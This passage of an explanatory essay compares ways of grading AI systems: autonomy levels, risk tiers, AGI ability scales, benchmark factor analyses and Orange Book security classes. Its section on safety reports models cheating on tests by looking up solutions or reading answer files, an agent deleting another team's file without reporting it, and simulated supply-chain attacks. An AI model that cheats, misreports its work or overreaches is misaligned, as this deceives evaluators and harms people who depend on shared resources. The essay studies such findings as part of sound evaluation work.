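These objections are stronger against the Pentagon's use of levels than against levels themselves. The task force noted that Sheridan's scale was meant to describe the state of an interaction at a given time, and that later planners turned it into a series of development goals. Separate levels for each function and mission phase would answer the objection about drones, but they would not stop planners from treating a higher level as a goal in itself.

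### What the board proposed instead

The task force proposed to examine every design from three angles:

- **Who is using the autonomy.** A vehicle's operator, a team leader and a mission commander need help with different things, such as steering, replanning and making sense of a battle.
- **When they are using it.** The best division of work may change between the start, middle and end of a mission.
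- **What the design gives up.** The task force listed five trade-offs. For instance, software that finds the best plan for expected conditions may cope badly with surprises, and giving people a wider view may overload them with data and slow their decisions.

This framework is more useful to a designer than a number would be, because it leads to questions about particular tasks. But it doesn't produce a grade, so an official who has to decide which robots need a special review could not set a threshold on it, and two assessors who filled it in for the same robot could not tell whether they agreed.

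The Pentagon adopted the framework only in part. Bornstein (2015), in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, summarised it at the start of a briefing on the department's autonomy research, for which the 2015 budget proposed $149 million. But he organised the research into four technical areas: machine perception and reasoning, interaction with people, teams of autonomous systems, and testing. The research kept the idea of a changing division of work, since one goal was for people and machines to adjust who has authority as the mission and their relative performance change.

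The Pentagon also kept separate categories for weapons. A directive from November 2012, four months after the board's report, distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets a person has selected, from autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Senior officials must give many autonomous weapons an extra review. Such a rule needs a dividing line, and the board's three angles do not supply one.

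### Evidence for an overall degree of automation

The best evidence for a single ordering comes from experiments on human performance. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They ordered the designs by *degree of automation*, which is higher if a machine takes over a later one of the four functions or does more of the same function. They then compared this order with how well people and machines performed together in routine conditions, and with people's workload, understanding of the situation and ability to cope when the automation failed.

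A higher degree of automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also made people worse at recovering from failures and left them with a poorer understanding of the situation. These problems seemed most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do.

The overall ordering was therefore informative, which counts against the board's claim that levels are of little use in design. But where the drawbacks appeared also supports grading the four functions separately, because a designer who knew only the overall degree of automation would not know whether a design had crossed that boundary. A higher degree of automation also improves some outcomes and worsens others.

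The choice between two designs can depend on how often the automation fails, which the degree of automation doesn't measure. Suppose that people using a design with little automation make errors in 5% of routine tasks and in 10% of tasks where the automation fails. With a more automated design, the figures are 2% and 50%.

| | Errors per 100 tasks if automation fails once | Errors per 100 tasks if automation fails ten times |
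|---|---|---|
| Less automated design | 5.05 | 5.5 |
| More automated design | 2.48 | 6.8 |

The more automated design halves errors if its automation is reliable but increases them if it is not, so a buyer needs to know the failure rate as well as the degree of automation.

An experiment typically compares versions of one system on one task, so it is fairly easy to say which version is more automated. This is harder in real workplaces. The researcher David Kaber questioned whether levels could guide the design of real systems, and Jamieson and Skraaning largely agreed. They argued that research should move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems designers face in real operating environments, where models based on human information processing may not describe what operators do. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defended the trade-off but accepted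 that the model might need simplifying or elaborating to address some of Kaber's concerns. The 18 experiments are good evidence that the trade-off exists, but weaker evidence of its size in a control room or on a battlefield.

### The user's role as a level

Designers of AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions to complete tasks, face a similar choice between one scale and several. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They name each of their five levels after the user's role:

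| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, but asks for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs approval for an important action |
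| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues describe one agent at all five autonomy levels to show that a developer can choose the level. In each case, the model, tools and computer are the same, and the user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy. At level 1, the user searches for studies and the agent suggests search terms. At level 5, the agent produces a whole report, including the data analysis and charts.

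This scale covers less than the four-part profile of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, which also grades efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Two contrasting agents show the difference. One is Feng and colleagues' example of an agent that can use only a calculator but runs constantly in the background without supervision. The other is an office assistant that can browse the web, run code and write documents, but proposes each step and waits for approval. Reasonable grades might be:

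| | Background calculator | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **Level by user's role** | 5 | 1 |
| **Autonomy in the four-part profile** | 5 or 1 | 2 |
| **Efficacy** | 2 | 3 |
| **Goal complexity** | 1 | 4 |
| **Generality** | 1 | 3 |

The calculator is at the top of the scale based on the user's role, and the assistant is at the bottom. The four-part profile shows why most people would still worry more about the assistant, especially if its user had begun to approve its proposals without reading them.

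The calculator's autonomy grade is ambiguous because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define the grades partly by how many tasks a system can do and partly by how little oversight it needs. The calculator does a single automated task, which suggests a 1, but it needs no oversight, which suggests a 5. The assistant dominates the calculator if the calculator gets a 1, but the two agents are incomparable if it gets a 5.

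Efficacy is also hard to grade for software. If the user turned off the approvals, the assistant could delete files or send emails without going through a person. That one change would raise its autonomy and probably its efficacy too, but deleting files and sending emails this way does not fit well into any of the three kinds of environment in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's lookup table.

The profile is useful in practice because each grade can inform a different precaution. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel link autonomy to the strength of oversight, efficacy to safety requirements, goal complexity to the methods for checking alignment, and generality to whether rules should cover one sector or many. They also recognise that these properties interact, since they consider full autonomy undesirable unless a system's effects are wholly contained and its capabilities are well aligned and significantly limited.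 An assessor who set the precautions for each grade separately would miss this interaction.

### Testing an agent's level of autonomy

Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could issue *autonomy certificates*, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the tools or environment changed. To find the agent's level, an evaluator would first let it attempt a set of tasks alone, then gradually add help from a user until the agent succeeded often enough. The least help it needed would determine its level.

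This test partly undoes the separation of autonomy from capability. Suppose the required success rate is 80%, and an agent achieves 60% alone, 70% when a user can approve its actions, and 85% when it can also ask for advice. The test puts this agent at level 3. If the developer then installs a better model and the agent achieves 82% alone, the test puts it at level 5, even though the developer has not changed the user's controls or role.

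A certificate meant to limit an agent's behaviour should depend on what the agent can do without permission. How much help the agent needs is still worth measuring, but as a separate grade. Feng and colleagues give a good reason to look at both. An agent that can earn money by itself only after a user clicks "approve" may be about as risky as one that needs no approval.

### Dimensional governance and its measurement problem

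In *Towards Adaptive Categories*, Engin and Hand (2025) want regulators to keep categories but derive them from measurements, and to update those measurements as a system changes. Their approach, which they call *dimensional governance*, has three dimensions: decision authority (who makes the decisions), process autonomy (how independently the system runs) and accountability (who is responsible when something goes wrong). They describe these dimensions as separable in theory but often correlated in practice.

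Engin and Hand give the example of an AI system that dispatches emergency services. At first, people make most of the decisions and it is clear who is responsible. As the city relies on it more, the system acts in real time, and responsibility spreads among dispatchers, developers and city managers. Regulators would watch for thresholds, such as the point at which people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples. Engin and Hand also warn against moving the thresholds too often, because developers need to know which rules apply.

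Engin and Hand compare this with credit scoring, where lenders measure borrowers continuously and adjust the score needed for a loan when the economy changes. But lenders can check their scores against repayment records for millions of loans, and regulators of AI agents have no comparable record. Engin and Hand also cite body mass index, which doctors calculate from height and weight and divide into categories. Unlike height and weight, authority and accountability have no units.

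Engin and Hand acknowledge that validated measures remain to be developed. They suggest, for example, that a hospital could track how often doctors override a diagnostic system, as a sign of how much authority the system has in practice. But the same override rate can have different causes. Suppose the system makes 10 errors in 100 cases and doctors correct 8 of them, an override rate of 8%, and a year later the rate is 2%. The system may now make only 2 errors, both of which the doctors correct. Or it may still make 10 errors, of which tired or trusting doctors correct only 2, leaving 8 uncorrected. The hospital would have to review a sample of cases independently to tell which had happened.

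Accountability is even harder to grade, because it is unclear what a higher grade would mean. Responsibility may lie with a doctor, a hospital or a software company, and these options have no natural ranking. A regulator could grade narrower properties, such as whether investigators can trace a decision or how quickly a patient gets compensation, but would then have several scales instead of one.

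### Turning profiles back into tiers

Organisations that assess many agents usually want a single result. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) converts a weighted average of an action's risk scores to a number from 0 to 100. In its sample thresholds, actions below 30 go ahead automatically and those at 60 or above go to a person. If eleven equally weighted dimensions score 10 and one scores 100, the average is 17.5, so the action would go ahead. AURA also measures how unevenly the risk is spread, which would flag this case for review, but only if someone acts on that measure.

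*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) builds a similar safeguard into the rule itself. An assessor scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its authority to act, the sensitivity of its data and whether anyone can reverse its actions. The framework averages the scores and also records the highest. An agent is placed in Tier 3, the highest tier, if it scores 3 on any dimension or is at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. Liu and colleagues call this the "critical dimension" approach.

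Here is how it treats three invented agents, assuming that none is at level 5:

| Agent | Scores | Average | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted payer | One 3 and eleven 1s | 1.17 | 3 |
| Document helper | Two 2s and ten 1s | 1.17 | 2 |
| All-round agent | Twelve 2s | 2.00 | 2 |

The payer has full authority to execute transactions, while the helper remembers a session and reads internal documents. Their average scores are identical and below 1.5, the framework's boundary between low and medium risk. The average alone would hide the payer's dangerous score, and the critical-dimension rule corrects this problem.

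It also makes the average redundant, though Liu and colleagues keep it to help separate low from medium risk. If every score is 1, the average must be 1. If the highest score is 2, the agent is in Tier 2 whatever its average, and if any score is 3, it is in Tier 3.

The rule therefore depends only on an agent's highest grade and, like other such rules, misses the combined effect of several moderate risks. It ranks the all-round agent below the payer, although the all-round agent is moderately risky in every respect and some of its risks could make others worse. That agent can modify content across several internal systems, in chains of steps that nobody can fully reverse. Placing every agent with an average of 2 or more in Tier 3 would correct this and make use of the average.

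Tier 3 would then be even more crowded. Twelve dimensions with three possible scores each allow 531,441 profiles, and 99.2% of them contain at least one 3. Of the seven typical agents that Liu and colleagues grade, four are in Tier 3 and three are in Tier 2. Even a tool that only suggests code to a programmer is in Tier 2, although in their own guide to coding assistants they expect such tools to be in Tier 1.

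Liu and colleagues accept that the rule may seem too restrictive, but argue that no number of low risks should offset a high one. The rule is a sensible basis for deciding which agents to examine closely, but it is less helpful for choosing safeguards, because a system that only advises doctors can be in the same tier as a surgical robot. A checklist of other risk factors, such as personal data and financial transactions, partly addresses this problem by affecting the recommended controls but not the tier.

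No aggregation rule can correct a wrong score. Liu and colleagues put decision-support systems in Tier 3, because some of them use regulated data, and agents that make purchases and payments in Tier 2. The payment agent scores 1 for its authority to act, a score the framework defines as "read-only or advisory". Full authority to execute transactions should score 3. With that correction, the payment agent's average would rise from 1.25 to 1.42, the same as the decision-support system's, and it would move to Tier 3.

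## Scales of general ability, and whether one number is enough

Researchers have tried to grade AI systems on overall ability as well as autonomy, usually to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as a person. If AI abilities rise together, one number for general ability could replace many separate grades and might also predict some dangers.

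### Performance, generality and autonomy

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine definitions of AGI and proposed a series of stages instead of a single finish line, with the SAE driving levels as a precedent. They grade performance mostly by comparison with adults who have the relevant skill, and they grade generality as either narrow or general. Leaving out level 0, for systems without AI, their table looks like this in shortened form:

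| Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Emerging (equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better) | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults) | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3: Expert (at least the 90th percentile) | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Virtuoso (at least the 99th percentile) | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
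| 5: Superhuman (better than everyone) | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, was four levels above ChatGPT in performance, but ChatGPT was more general, so neither could be ranked above the other overall. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that two grades of generality were too few and proposed five.

A general system's performance level already combines many grades, because it is the level the system reaches on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues declined to fix what "most" means, though they expected a very high percentage. Suppose a system is Expert on 85 tasks out of 100 and Emerging on the other 15. It is an Expert AGI if "most" means 80%, but only an Emerging AGI, two levels lower, if "most" means 90%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several ways of defining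 AGI, notes that there is no established procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks.

Morris and colleagues recommended that developers publish the mix of levels behind a system's overall level. They also thought that the order in which a system acquires skills could affect safety, since one that learned chemical engineering before ethical reasoning might be dangerous. They expected an Expert AGI to displace more workers than a Competent one but to make fewer mistakes, so not every risk grows with the level.

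Morris and colleagues, like Feng and colleagues, treat autonomy as a designer's choice, separate from ability. Their six levels of autonomy run from doing a task without AI, through using AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator or expert, to a fully autonomous agent. Better systems make higher autonomy practical, and they predicted that fully autonomous agents would probably need a Virtuoso AGI. That prediction was about what would work well, and a company could still run a weaker model unsupervised.

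### Ten abilities and one total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten abilities, following a classification that psychologists derived from correlations between people's scores on many cognitive tests. Each ability contributes up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. The table gives the paper's scores for GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) next to those of an invented system.

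| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Invented system |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 3 |
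| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **57** |

GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on every ability, so any sensible way of combining the scores would rank it at least as high. But the invented system has the same total as GPT-5 with very different abilities. GPT-5 can do calculus but can't learn anything lasting from its work, while the invented system remembers everything but can't do arithmetic. The invented system would also need different precautions, because someone would have to check its arithmetic and its memory could carry a password or a malicious instruction from one session into the next.

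A total of 100 is unambiguous, because a system can reach it only with full marks for all ten abilities. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that, below that, an average lets exceptional performance in one area hide a complete absence of ability in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, has the opposite fault, because a single zero makes the whole result zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing memories, so both would get zero overall, and the result would show none of the progress between them.

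Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. Reynolds considers memory more essential than speed, because a slow system can still learn and reason over time, but one that retains nothing cannot build on experience. Reynolds gives an example of better weights, based partly on how closely each ability tracks general intelligence in people: 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 12% each for working memory and literacy, 8% each for vision and hearing, 7% each for storing memories and retrieving them, and 6% for speed.

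With these weights, GPT-4 scores 30%, GPT-5 scores 64% and the invented system scores 58%. GPT-5's inability to store memories now lowers its total less than before, and the invented system falls behind it despite having a perfect memory, which is hard to reconcile with the argument for changing the weights. Reynolds presents the weights as a starting point and recommends publishing both totals and treating a difference of more than 10 points as a sign of an uneven profile. GPT-5's totals differ by only 7 points, even though its individual scores range from 0 to 10.

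Reynolds also objects that Hendrycks and colleagues test each system only once. A model might score 80% on retrieving facts when it can consult a long text, but only 20% a day later without the text. Reynolds therefore proposes three further measures: whether a model's profile keeps its shape when conditions change, whether the model retains what someone taught it, and whether it corrects its mistakes after feedback. Reynolds combines the three using a geometric mean, which a weak score lowers more than it would an ordinary average. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give about 0.54, compared with an ordinary average of 0.67. Reynolds still wants evaluators to publish all three scores, because systems with the same combined score can have different weaknesses.

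### Do AI abilities rise together?

The choice of weights would hardly matter if all the abilities rose together. Researchers test whether they do by comparing models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. They use factor analysis, or the related principal component analysis, to look for a few underlying quantities that account for most of the variation in the scores.

The studies disagree about how many factors explain models' test scores. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws*, found that the first component explained roughly 80% of the variance on standard benchmarks across about 80 public models, and the first three about 97%. Ilić (2023)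 found a single general factor. The *ADELE technical blog*, which describes a newer evaluation method, presents such conflicting results as a sign that the studies did not meet the conditions for factor analysis. One condition is that the tests cover nearly all the relevant abilities, and psychologists took decades to assemble such a set of tests for people.

The research institute Epoch AI has built a single scale from a more varied set of benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had taken only some of the tests, so about four fifths of the possible scores were missing. To compare models that had taken different tests, they assumed that a model's score depends on its capability *C*, the benchmark's difficulty *D*, and a slope *a* for how sharply scores rise with capability:

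score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The fit put GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1, the formula predicts 40% for GPT-4 and 66% for GPT-5. With the same difficulty and a slope of 3, the predictions are 23% and 88%.

This simple formula explained 81% of the variation, on average, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The capability numbers also explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the *time horizon*, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. Individual benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62% of that variation. This is good evidence for one number, because the time horizon comes from separate tests of long tasks.

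Epoch AI now publishes the results as the Epoch Capabilities Index, rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so a gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This makes it an interval scale in Stevens's terms, unlike a safety level, although the equal units come from the assumed formula. The units don't measure danger, so a rise from 140 to 150 could add far more risk than a rise from 100 to 110.

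Ho and colleagues wrote that a single number "of course" cannot cleanly capture a model's capabilities, and the errors in their predictions had a pattern. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for such patterns with principal component analysis. The first component captured about half of the variance, and all its main weights were positive, as expected for a measure of general ability. The second was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at completing tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude.

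The post describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on every task, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. The "Claudiness" component is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models had not also become exceptional at mathematics.

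The difference matters for safety because a correlation that depends on developers' priorities can disappear when those priorities change. If the correlation does depend on them, a company that trained a model heavily on biology could make it dangerous in that field without changing its general score much. It could also leave dangerous skills out without making the model worse at anything else.

### What a strong first factor can hide

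Part of the correlation between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. That is high enough to support a single index, but two benchmarks with that correlation would still rank nearly a quarter of pairs of models in opposite orders. Epoch AI warned that correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks that cover a wide range of release dates. Some of its data go back to GPT-2, released in 2019, which almost any test would rank below a model from 2025.

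Benchmark scores correlate less strongly when the models being compared are closer in general ability. Suppose that a model's score on each benchmark is the sum of its general ability and an unrelated skill specific to that benchmark. If general ability has a variance of 3 across all models and each specific skill has a variance of 1, any two benchmarks have a correlation of 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. Among models released in the same year, general ability might have a variance of only 0.5, which lowers the correlation to 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or 0.33. Regulators and customers usually have to choose between current models, for which one number is much less informative than the correlation across all models suggests.

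The choice of benchmarks also shapes the general factor. When Epoch AI built a separate index for cybersecurity, it had to add 34 benchmarks, because the general index included almost none in that field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* also covers mathematics and software engineering. A model that scores 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics as a typical model with an overall score of 160. Epoch AI scales each index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so the separate indices can show which models are specialised but not which field is advancing fastest.

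The variance outside the first component can include real abilities as well as measurement error. A component needs several benchmarks that vary together. If only one benchmark tests whether a model can plan a laboratory procedure, an unusually high score on it will look like a random deviation. This weakens the case for dismissing everything after the first two components as noise, particularly for dangerous abilities, which public benchmarks often do not test.

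Even small deviations from the predicted score can change a safety decision near a threshold. Suppose that general ability explains 80% of the variance on a test of dangerous knowledge, that scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and that a model needs stronger safeguards at 50 points. The remaining 20% of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. If a model's general ability predicts a score of 45, and the deviations follow a normal distribution, the model has a 13% chance of reaching 50. A company that relied on the general score would leave about one in eight such models without the stronger safeguards they need. The company could use the general score to decide which models to test first, but it would still have to run the test.

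### Does safety follow ability?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. They use the word to mean presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. They used principal component analysis to compute a general capability score from standard benchmarks, then correlated that score with models' results on safety benchmarks.

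Some of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. These included TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests whether they can recognise common moral judgements. Social bias and resistance to jailbreaks were much less closely linked to capability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were more dangerous because they knew more.

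A developer whose new model improves on TruthfulQA may therefore have done nothing specifically for safety. Fewer false answers still help users, but a general ability score would largely have predicted the improvement. A low correlation with capability does not prove that a safety benchmark is good, because random scores would also be uncorrelated with capability.

Newer evidence concerns propensity. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports separate results for different hazards, including how often 20 models cheat across 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report. Selected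 results from the two sources are:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

This order only partly matches a ranking by capability. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Fable 5.2 at its highest setting first in November 2026, but the model tied for fifth on Gray Swan's test, with the same cheating rate as Opus 5.5. Still, the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and newer models often did better than older ones from the same company. Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and every Gemini 4 model in the test cheated less than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

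Twenty models are too few to establish how closely cheating follows capability. In a random sample of this size, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.77, which covers anything from almost no relationship to a strong one. The real uncertainty is greater because models from the same company often share data and training methods, so the 20 models are not independent observations. Newer models might cheat less because they are more capable, or because their developers have worked specifically on reducing cheating. The rates for individual models are also uncertain. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so the order near the top is in some doubt, though the gap between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash is not.

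Models also rank differently on different safety properties. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. So a company that needs an agent to process emails from strangers might reasonably prefer a model that is not the best on cheating. Cheating on ordinary tasks is also not a reliable guide to behaviour in more dangerous settings. In September, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. This does not contradict Gray Swan's test, in which Astra came first, because AISI tested an earlier version with the cyber safeguards turned off.

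Cheating can also distort capability scores. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some had searched the internet for published solutions, and others had read the answers from the test's files. The strictest instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. A study that correlated pass rates with cheating could therefore find that "more capable" models cheat more, partly because cheating had raised their scores.

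According to The Decoder, AISI warned that more capable models could find ways to cheat that are harder to detect and more harmful when they succeed, even if they cheat no more often. AISI used an automated monitor to count cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, and it treats the results as lower estimates because the monitor can miss cases.

### Predicting success from a profile

Profiles of ability would be more useful if they could predict how a model will do on a new task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) presents a method for this called ADeLe. The method describes each task by its demands on 18 scales, which cover abilities such as reasoning and attention, several fields of knowledge, and other features that make a task harder. A language model rates each demand using written criteria, starting at 0 for no demand.

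The evaluators then compare a model's successes and failures with the demands of the tasks. On each scale, the model's ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time. To predict the result on a new task, they rate its demands and give the ratings to a statistical program trained on the model's earlier results.

For example, suppose model P has an ability of 4 in reasoning and 2 in chemistry, and model Q has 2 in reasoning and 4 in chemistry. Both average 3. A task that demands 3 in chemistry and 1 in reasoning is probably too hard for P and easy for Q, but the averages give no reason to expect a difference. If the task were part of making a dangerous chemical, an evaluator who knew only the averages would apply the same safeguards to both models.

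Zhou and colleagues applied the method to 15 language models and about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its predictions were about 88% accurate for leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o. It did better than programs that predicted success from the text of the questions, especially on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. The accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the models' success rates, because someone who always predicted success for a model that passed 80% of its tasks would be right 80% of the time. The advantage on unfamiliar tasks is stronger evidence, since it suggests that the demand ratings capture something that carries over between benchmarks.

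The comparison with text-based programs does not show how much 18 scales improve on a single ability score. A fairer test would give one predictor only the model's overall ability and the task's overall difficulty, give another the full profile, and compare them on the same new tasks. Ho and colleagues' results suggest that the single score would do well, at least at predicting a model's average on a familiar kind of benchmark. The full profile could help more with individual tasks that have unusual demands, where an overall score is also most likely to miss a dangerous skill.

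An ability profile still leaves out propensity. An evaluator who fitted ADeLe's scales to pass rates like those in Kouremetis's study would credit some models with cybersecurity skills when the models had only looked up the answers. The evaluator would have to remove those passes before fitting the scales, and report how often each model cheats as a separate grade.

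## Security certification from the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

A product's protections and the strength of the evidence that they work are separate properties, but one grade can easily mix them, as Anthropic's grade for alignment risk does. People who certify computer security have faced this problem since the 1980s. They call the protections *functions* and the strength of the evidence *assurance*.

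### One scale for functions and evidence

The US criteria for trusted computers appeared in August 1983 and became a Department of Defense standard in December 1985, according to the National Computer Security Center, the government body that evaluated products against them. Everyone called them the Orange Book, after the colour of the cover. They had seven classes, and a system had to meet the requirements of its own class and all the classes below it:

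| Class | Main functions added | Main evidence added |
|---|---|---|
| D | None: for systems that failed evaluation | None |
| C1 | Users log in and control who may open their files | Tests for obvious ways around the protections |
| C2 | An audit log links actions to individual users | A search for obvious flaws in how the system isolates its resources |
| B1 | Labels mark how secret each file is, and the system enforces them | Experts analyse the design and code, and the maker fixes the flaws they find |
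| B2 | Labels and controls cover the whole system | A formal model of the security rules, and a search for hidden channels |
| B3 | Alerts for security events, and secure recovery after a failure | A protective core small enough to analyse thoroughly |
| A1 | None | Formal methods to verify the design |

The Department of Defense (1985) described features and assurance as "two distinct sets of requirements", but it gave each system only one class. Every step from C1 to B3 required more of both. Only the step from B3 to A1 required more assurance without requiring more features.

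Combining them made some sense for the armed forces. A computer that holds top-secret files and has users with different clearances needs both labels and strong evidence that the labels work. The department wanted only a few classes, which officials could easily use to make decisions. A government guide hosted by the Federation of American Scientists quotes a national policy that gave agencies five years to provide "Controlled Access Protection", the name of class C2, on systems with classified or sensitive information. The guide also refers to a procedure for working out the lowest acceptable class from the risk.

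The classes worked less well for simple products. Suppose a company makes a small device that lets data into a secret network and lets nothing out, and mathematicians have proved its few hundred lines of code correct. Even C1 requires a system to make users log in and to control which files each user can open. The device has no users or files, so a strict reading of the criteria puts it in class D with the systems that failed.

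If a company proved that every line of an ordinary C2 system was correct, the system would still remain in C2 because it has no labels. The class was therefore roughly the lower of two grades, one for functions and one for evidence, and a buyer could not tell which of the two had limited a product's class.

The department had anticipated part of this problem, writing that evaluators might have to interpret the required features for special systems, such as communications processors. The National Computer Security Center's *Computer Security Subsystems* later extended the criteria to products that provide only part of a system's security. This helped, but each new kind of product could need another such document.

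The National Research Council's *The Orange Book* (1991) criticised the evaluation process for giving makers no reward for security beyond the listed requirements. It also found that the process put too much emphasis on secrecy for many commercial users, and too little on networks and on protecting data from unauthorised changes. Correcting this emphasis would require a wider choice of functions as well as separating assurance from functions.

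### Europe separates the grades

In 1991, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom agreed on shared criteria, which Britain's Department of Trade and Industry published as *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (1991), or ITSEC. The sponsor of an evaluation, usually the product's maker, described the product's functions in a document called a security target. Evaluators then graded their confidence that the maker had implemented those functions correctly, from E0 (inadequate) to E6 (highest).

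Sponsors could write their own list of functions or use one of ten example classes, five of which matched the functions of the Orange Book. A C2 system corresponded to function class F-C2 with level E2, and an A1 system to F-B3 with E6. Those five function classes and the six passing levels allow 30 combinations, and the Orange Book had a class for only six of them. The one-way device could now be rated E6 with a short list of functions, and the proven C2 system could be rated F-C2 with E6.

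The other five example classes covered different needs, such as keeping a service available. Availability is neither a higher nor a lower grade of secrecy, so functions no longer formed a single scale.

ITSEC warned that some of the new combinations of functions and assurance would make little sense. Few buyers would want a system that separates military secrets if the evidence that it did so was weak. Functions and assurance are separable, but buyers who need more of one often need more of the other. This is why the Orange Book's classes suited its original users fairly well.

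The E levels still combined several things. All of a product's functions had to meet the same level, so a sponsor who wanted stronger evidence for the most important ones might have to write a second security target. A product could also get an E0 because it had a flaw or because its maker had not supplied enough information. ITSEC did add a separate grade of basic, medium or high for how well the product's mechanisms could withstand direct attack.

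### Protection Profiles and assurance levels

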